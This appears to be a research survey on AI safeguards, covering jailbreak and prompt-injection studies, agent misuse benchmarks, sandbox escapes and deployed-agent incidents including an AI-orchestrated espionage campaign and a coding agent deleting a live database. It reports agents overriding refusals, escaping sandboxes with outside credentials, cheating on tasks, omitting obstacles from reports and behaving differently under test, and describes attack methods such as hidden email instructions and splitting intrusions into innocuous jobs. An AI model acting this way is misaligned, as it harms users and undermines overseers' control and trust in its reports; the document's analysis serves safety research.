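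For LlamaGuard, the result Young calls inverse scaling depends mostly on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The small version caught far more of the harmful prompts than the large one but misjudged over a third of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, the small version would score about 61% and the large one about 60%. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, still far more than a typical chatbot receives, the small version would score 64% and the large one 97%. Neither would be much use as a safeguard, because the small version would block or misread a large share of harmless prompts and the large one would miss most attacks.

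The smaller ShieldGemma is arguably the stronger classifier, because it caught many more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only slightly more harmless ones. But its score depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, ranging from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates. That 20.7-point range is much wider than the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes.

Young suggests that smaller classifiers may overfit less to familiar examples and so generalise better. The 145 prompts written for the study offer little support for this. The larger ShieldGemma scored slightly higher than the smaller one, at 29.7% against 27.6%. The smaller LlamaGuard scored much higher than the larger one, but 135 of the prompts were harmful, which favours classifiers that flag many prompts.

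### Across developers

Comparisons between companies' models cover a wider range of sizes, including the frontier. They are also much harder to interpret.

A safety test may mainly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues discussed this problem in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If a truthfulness test consists of difficult factual questions, for example, a model that knows more will score higher even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest. Researchers can check for this by correlating safety scores with capability scores across many models. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that capability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in safety scores, leaving little that could reflect safety itself.

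Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that models with more pretraining compute were less robust on jailbreak tests. This correlation doesn't prove that scale weakens safeguards, because the models also differed in how much safety work their developers had done.

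A correlation between model size and attack success rate can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, one company does little safety training, and attacks succeed 40% of the time on both its models, which have 5 billion and 20 billion parameters. Another company does a lot of safety training, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on both its models, which have 200 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Size has no effect within either company, but a chart of all four models would make the larger ones look much safer. If the companies swapped safety programmes, the chart would make the larger models look more dangerous.

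*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be harder to break (ρ = −0.64), but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, more than three times the rate for the Llama model of nearly the same size.

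*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between developers. GPT-4 Turbo resisted seven kinds of attack more consistently than DeepSeek's models did. The researchers think stronger safety training probably explains the difference. That is a reasonable guess, but GPT-4 Turbo's size is undisclosed, so the effect of training can't be separated from that of scale.

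Charts of safety against intelligence, such as the one that accompanies the Artificial Analysis index, don't directly show the effect of size, because intelligence is a test score that better training can raise without adding parameters. The index also includes classifiers only when it tests closed models, so if the most intelligent models are mostly closed, the benefit of the classifiers will look like a benefit of intelligence.

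Recent frontier results suggest that the developer matters a great deal to how well a model resists attacks. On Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol gave a harmful answer to 2.3% of chemical attacks and 3.3% of biological ones, somewhat more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon's rates were about two to four times as high as either model's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300, though Li's tentative estimates put that model above GPT-5.5 in size. None of these models' sizes is public, so the comparison can't rule out some effect of scale, but size alone is a poor predictor of which models resist attacks.

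### More reasoning per answer

A developer can also use more compute on each answer without adding parameters. The effect is easy to test in reasoning models, because researchers can send the same attacks to one model and vary only how long it reasons. Zaremba and colleagues did this with o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks.

In one set of tests, researchers gave a model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore a marked part of the prompt. The attacker filled that part with examples of wrong answers to try to make the model answer "42" or add one to the correct result. The attack worked better with more examples, but for any number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

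A harder version of the attack, meant to make the model multiply the correct answer by seven, fits the idea that a model's ability can help the attacker. When the model reasoned very little, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't follow the pattern. The attack succeeded more often when the model reasoned somewhat more, but failed again when it reasoned a lot more.

The team then tried 35 published jailbreaks on 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies. It scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request, as if the attacker knew which jailbreaks would work best. Robustness rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

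Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

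An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so if attempts were independent, its standard error would be about a fifth of its value. The middle three levels are therefore indistinguishable, and the gap between the top and bottom is only about two standard errors. The success rates of the reused prompts show the same trend, which makes a real benefit more likely. Still, 23 attempts is not many for a determined person.

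Longer reasoning gave little protection against requests that were harmful only in context. An attacking program had up to 25 attempts to rewrite each harmful request, often removing the stated bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. It succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the grader judged answers against the original harmful request, while the model saw only a rewritten one that its policy might allow.

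One broader explanation is that a model must have rules, know them, distinguish its instructions from other text, and apply the rules to the case in front of it. Extra reasoning helps the model apply rules but can't repair a vague or missing one. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, and one such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning as a possible sign of this attack.

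Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open-weight models, like OpenAI's models, became more robust when made to reason for longer. But when an attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. A model may write something harmful before it decides to refuse. If each page of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of containing such material (an invented rate), ten pages would have a 9.6% chance. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, whereas a company can hide the reasoning of a closed model.

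Reasoning also protects a model more when the model is already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found this consistently and reports that differences in model size did not explain the results. The paper hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles something in the training data. It concludes that developers can get more from reasoning by first training the model on attacks, even lightly. On this account, longer reasoning makes safety training more effective but can't replace it.

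### Size, training effort or classifiers

The best evidence for classifiers and for safety training comes from experiments that kept the model's size the same. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, adding classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked against refusal training alone. Five rounds of adversarial training had a similarly large effect on Howe's models. Changing a model's size, by contrast, sometimes helped, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made the model easier to attack.

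Training also explains differences between models of the same size. In Young's test, the four classifiers with 8 billion parameters scored from 48.4% to 85.3%, while the largest gap between two sizes of the same release was 11.5 points. Some of the 37-point range reflects familiarity with published prompts, which also comes from training. The top classifier scored 91.0% on those prompts and 33.8% on new ones.

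It is hard to say whether refusal training or classifiers contribute more to the safeguards of today's frontier models, because outsiders usually attack both together and the two address different weaknesses. The evidence for classifiers is stronger than the evidence for refusal training on narrow subjects such as chemical weapons, but not on subjects developers can't block broadly.

Larger models may still learn more from safety training. Howe's results support this for models of up to about 12 billion parameters on simple tasks. A developer could test it at the frontier by giving a small and a large model the same safety training and sending both the same attacks, first with classifiers off and then with them on. The developer would also have to let attackers adapt to each model, since the attacks that work best on a small model may not work best on a large one.

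Scale can also strengthen safeguards through a company's own rules. A developer may give a more capable model stronger protections because it thinks the model might be more dangerous, as happened with Claude Opus 4, even if the model's size does not make it harder to jailbreak.

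## Chat and tool use compared: whether safeguards carry over to agents

A chatbot's refusal of a harmful request ends the conversation, but an agent can refuse in words and then act anyway. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) asked an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview to get into another person's account by guessing the answer to a security question. The agent declined five times in a row, then clicked on the question to look for one it could answer.

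That user had bad intentions, but agents can also do harm when the user has none.

| Problem | Who wants the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A user tells a browser agent to open accounts under a false identity |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who wrote something the agent reads | A marketing email gets the agent to hide an urgent message from the user |
| Overreach | Nobody | An agent that lacks access to a file uses a password it found elsewhere |

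### Why refusals may not carry over

Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusal training may not cover an agent's work. The training tends to use short prompts, while an agent's prompt contains web pages and a record of its earlier actions. The training examples may also include few of the harmful tasks that a browser makes possible.

Sometimes a series of steps is harmful even though each step looks harmless. For example, one login attempt is ordinary, but repeated guesses at someone else's password are an attack, and a model that judges each step separately may not refuse any of them.

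In prompt injection the user's own request is innocent, and in overreach nobody has made a harmful request that the model could refuse.

### Misuse: the same request in chat and in a browser

Kumar's team wrote chat and browser versions of 100 harmful tasks. One chat request was for an email persuading someone to share a social security number. In the browser version, the agent had to write the email to a particular address. The harm lay in the text for 47 tasks and in the actions for the other 53. The team ran eight models in the same scaffold, mostly on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged whether each model had attempted the harmful task.

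| Model | Attempted in chat | Attempted in a browser | In a browser, after people reworded refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 10% | 73% |

Before any rewording, the average rate rose from about 5% in chat to 31% in the browser. Long prompts alone don't explain the rise. When the researchers added a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini's rate went up, from 5% to 8%.

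The scaffold probably contributed, because it ran the model again after a refusal, for up to ten steps. If a model had an independent 90% chance of refusing at each step, it would refuse all ten only 35% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but a scaffold that stopped at the first refusal would have prevented the attempt on the security question.

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap with different tasks. They wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. One task is to find someone who makes fake passports and order one by email. Each task needs two to eight tools, all harmless imitations. A program checks the steps and gives partial credit, so an agent that agrees to help but does the job badly gets a low score.

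Without a jailbreak, refusal rates varied widely among the 15 models. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. For four models, the team also wrote similar requests that needed only a chat answer.

| Model | Refused as agent | Refused in chat | As agent, with jailbreak | In chat, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
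| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/44, so each probably comes from 44 requests. If so, every Claude model refused only three more requests in chat than as an agent without a jailbreak. A difference that small is weak evidence for any one model, though it went the same way for all four. With the jailbreak, the gap widened for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat.

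The models could identify as harmful many of the requests they had carried out. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. Mistral Large 2's rate rose only to 32.7%, and fell to zero when they also used the jailbreak.

The jailbreak barely reduced the agents' abilities. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks.

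### Misuse tests since 2024

Studies from 2025 found similar gaps. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a web agent with the model it ran on. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the model refused every malicious task when used alone, but the agent failed to refuse 46.6% of them. The survey also reports that attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when models were put inside coding agents.

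Anthropic now tests its new models for malicious use as coding and computer-use agents. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

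These results compare agents only with other agents, so they do not show how much of the gap between chat and tool use remains. Developers could measure it directly by repeating the 2024 design, giving the same model matched requests in both settings.

### Prompt injection: two public competitions

The US standards agency NIST calls prompt injection "agent hijacking". AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests for it by giving an agent a harmless request and putting the attacker's instructions in a tool's output. The benchmark doesn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen.

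Public competitions, unlike fixed benchmarks, produce new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

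Participants who attacked as the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who hid instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. Dividing successes by attempts instead gives a lower rate of 3.4%. The gap between direct and hidden attacks suggests that refusal training, which deals mainly with what users ask for, gives much less protection against hidden instructions. But some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks, since one group of scenarios had no hidden attacks.

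The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario.

Larger models were not reliably safer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet found no matching improvement in resistance to attacks. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. These results were less encouraging than those from OpenAI's own experiments with reasoning.

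A follow-up competition also required attacks to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read, then give the user a normal-looking summary that left it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

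Robustness again depended more on the developer than on ability. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score on a difficult science exam and the attack success rate was −0.31. Ability would account for about 10% of the variation, and with so few models even that could easily be chance. Among Claude models, the more capable ones had lower attack success rates, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

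Attacks that broke strong models often worked on weaker ones. Of the 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the best-defended model therefore has a good chance of breaking the others, so shared weaknesses are a bigger worry than one would expect from the low average attack success rates.

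The attackers could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, information they would often lack in practice. But they had only one turn, and a real attacker might be able to send a second email after seeing how the agent responded to the first.

### Newer injection rates

Developers now publish prompt-injection results with new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that when OpenAI tested its three GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded least often against Luna (2.94%), slightly more often against Terra (3.32%) and most often against Sol (3.77%). The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. OpenAI trained an attacking program, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses and used its attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defences. Training against one attacker may do less to stop others, so a low rate on OpenAI's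 own test is only partial evidence that the model would resist human attackers in a public competition.

Attack success rates can depend as much on the test as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the public competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The table compares the benchmark results with those expected if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

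| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

At 100 attempts, the measured success rate is far below what it would be if the attempts were independent. Nearly every attack probably fails in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds quickly. But 63% is still far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account, if an attacker can keep trying.

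Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result of any model yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. An agent's resistance to attack also depends on whether a developer switches on its other safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, 31% of the time before those safeguards were switched on.

VentureBeat also points out that the leading companies use different tests. Anthropic's tests include Gray Swan's attacks and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI tests connections to outside services, so a buyer can't use the published percentages to compare their models.

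### Overreach: leaving the sandbox

An agent may break a rule because the rule keeps it from finishing a task. Anthropic tests for this by deliberately weakening a sandbox and checking whether the model takes advantage. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 escaped less often in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

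The rate fell from 39% to 3.1% between versions released five months apart. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to mean much. The sandbox had known weaknesses, so the percentages measure how often a model used an available way out, and a well-built sandbox should have fewer of these.

Mythos 5.2 also flagged possible tests of itself more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement could be caution that appears only in tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, so the sandbox results are probably a fair guide to its behavior too.

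Even an intact sandbox can have flaws. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner of Anthropic's saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In its own monitoring, the company found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, 10 million outputs could include up to 1,000 such cases.

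*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't know the file was missing may rely on an incomplete report. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

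An agent can also overreach by cheating. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. As with prompt injection, models that different companies released within days of each other differed by a factor of ten or more.

### Safeguards for agents and what they cost

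Many safeguards for agents are built into the scaffold or the user's accounts. They can limit prompt injection and overreach, but a malicious user who controls the scaffold can approve every action and give the agent any password. Preventing misuse therefore depends most on measures the developer controls, such as refusal training, monitoring on its own servers and account bans.

**Permission prompts.** Asking the user before each risky action takes time and attention. If a task includes 60 such actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends ten minutes approving them and has to stay nearby throughout. People who see dozens of requests may also start approving them without reading. Developers can limit prompts to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, but an attack can also begin with a routine-looking action, such as opening a file.

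A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whether it has made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. It can also block things the agent needs. For example, a coding agent without internet access can't download a missing software package or look up recent documentation. If the user opens a connection for this, an attacker may be able to use the same connection to send data out.

**Limited credentials.** An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward the user's files by email, whatever instructions a message contains, but it also can't send a reply the user wants. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of browser agents, reports that the company Browser Use recommended accounts with few privileges and lists of permitted websites as part of the protection against injection. These limits work well for a fixed routine, such as downloading invoices from one supplier. They are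 harder to set for open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which websites the agent will need.

**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** A scaffold can label a web page's contents as data, and training can teach the model to ignore instructions in the page. This sometimes fails because the model still reads both the trusted and the untrusted text. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text from deciding what the agent does. For example, one model could plan the steps after seeing only the user's request, while another reads the web pages but has no tools and can return only a price or a date. Hidden instructions could still produce a false price, but they couldn't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

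This design would probably give the strongest protection against prompt injection, but it also rules out the most useful work. For example, an agent fixing a program has to read an error message before choosing its next step, and an agent asked to do what a client's email requests has to take instructions from the email.

**Action monitors.** *Browser agents are less safe than their underlying models* (2025) reports a test in which Invariant Labs added checks to a browser agent. The agent completed 67 of Kumar's 100 harmful tasks without the checks and none with them. The result comes from the company that built the checks, and it means little without a matching test on harmless tasks.

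False alarms are more disruptive in a long task than in a chat. Suppose a monitor blocks one in 200 harmless answers or actions. A chatbot user would lose one answer in 200, but an agent that takes 200 actions would have a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once. A monitor also requires extra computing, and it delays every action it has to approve unless it runs alongside the agent, as OpenAI's does.

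## Records of deployed agents: use, misuse and documentation

A permission prompt protects only the users who leave it on. A developer can use its logs to find out how many do, which laboratory tests can't show.

### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company can follow whole sessions. On its public API, which other businesses use to run Claude in their own products, it sees individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions.

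The study timed each Claude Code run from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell because of new users, who doubled the customer base by mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

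The rise was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than people gave them, and contrasts a 99.9th percentile run length of about 42 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This contrast is weak support, as the company partly acknowledges, because METR measures how long tasks take humans, and an agent could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute run. Data from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude itself judged whether tasks succeeded.

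Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all of Claude Code's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

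That may be right, but the most experienced users in this comparison are unusual. The approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Some of them probably trusted the agent from the start, while people who were disappointed with it gave up early. The logs also record interruptions but not whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of runs.

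The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of all its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action.

### What the samples miss

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

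Sampling by tool call over-represents agents that make many calls. If one coding agent makes 180 calls to fix a program and ten booking agents make two calls each, coding accounts for 90% of the calls but only one of the 11 jobs. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, but its share of jobs could be much smaller.

The sample could also miss a rare and dangerous use, because Anthropic protects privacy by dropping any group of tasks with too few customers. Anthropic cannot always tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest groups in the sample looked like security tests.

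These patterns may not hold for other products. Anthropic cites an analysis of Perplexity's usage in which productivity and learning tasks dominated. OpenAI's data on its own researchers cover agents' success rates and costs, so the data can't confirm the approval rates. Outsiders have also begun to collect telemetry. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines Claude Code records with GitHub activity, which makes it possible to compare long runs with the work they produced.

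A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is broad, but it averages only 1.7 sessions per person, so it is poorly suited to tracking how individuals' habits change.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign run through Claude Code. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

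The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude Code, equipped mostly with freely available security tools. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, so there was little to trigger the model's refusal training.

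Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in.

It isn't clear what the 80% to 90% is a share of. In one example from the full report, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time. But the operator also decided to attack, so counting decisions instead of hours or commands would give a very different percentage.

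The cover story worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity then triggered detection. At its peak the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) Speed made the attack efficient but probably also conspicuous. An attacker who spread the same requests over months and many accounts might have gone unnoticed.

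Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the attackers had the extra work of checking its results.

Outside experts were sceptical, and many of the complaints that The Stack collected concerned missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as web addresses and file signatures, which threat reports normally include so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun wasn't neutral either, because Meta released open-weight models.

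Others doubted how independent the agent had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called it a hybrid operation under human direction and said ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but found it alarming that an AI had largely coordinated them. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security entrepreneur Dan Tentler didn't believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

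Tentler's objection looks weaker now, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The objection about missing evidence still stands, because the 80% to 90% figure is one company's estimate from logs that no outsider has seen. None of these critics gave a reason to think the campaign didn't happen.

### From advice to delegation

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described people adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it. Developers' reports from 2026 suggest this pattern changed for hacking but much less for fraud and propaganda.

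The evidence for hacking comes mainly from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The company says the 2025 group's way of working has spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, which it links to Russian espionage, had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. In an extortion case, criminals took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

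This report is easier to check than the 2025 one because it names the malware in the Russian case and cites a Microsoft report on the same method of theft. It also shows a weakness in account bans. One criminal stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the misuse appeared under the victim's name.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 came out in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and attackers with a working setup on an older model had little reason to switch.

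Google's reports show a similar trend but differ somewhat on timing. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* says that attackers used AI mainly to save time in early 2025 and moved to highly autonomous attacks over the following months. Yet the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described the last quarter of 2025 in terms of productivity gains. By May, the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use, which describes volume more than autonomy.

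OpenAI's cases look quite different. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. The cases in the full February report are mostly scams and covert influence operations. In August the company banned accounts belonging to a scam network in Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October OpenAI banned a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

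Hacking may suit agents better than romance scams, which depend on winning someone's trust over weeks. An intrusion happens on computers, and the agent gets immediate feedback on whether a password works, much as a coding agent does when it runs a test.

The contrast could also come from what each company chose to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Suppose a company catches 1,000 misusers, of whom 50 delegate whole tasks to agents, and publishes the 30 most novel cases. All 30 could involve delegation even though only 5% of the misusers delegated. The reports therefore show that several kinds of attacker delegate whole tasks to agents, but not how common this is.

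Including undetected cases would change the recorded pattern of misuse again. Monitoring that reacts to sustained activity will mostly find large, fast operations. Anthropic notes that free software now reproduces much of the scaffolding that attackers need. Someone who runs this software with an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record in any developer's logs.

### A database lost in nine seconds

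The best-known agent accident of 2026 involved no attacker. On 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, had wiped the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

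The agent should have been working only in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had an access token with broad permissions that also worked on the live system, and Railway's service required no confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model, which seems fair because a token limited to staging would have contained the mistake whatever the model did.

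The accident also shows that watching an agent is not always enough to supervise it, because nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds. For actions like this one, a user needs either a confirmation step or a way to undo the damage.

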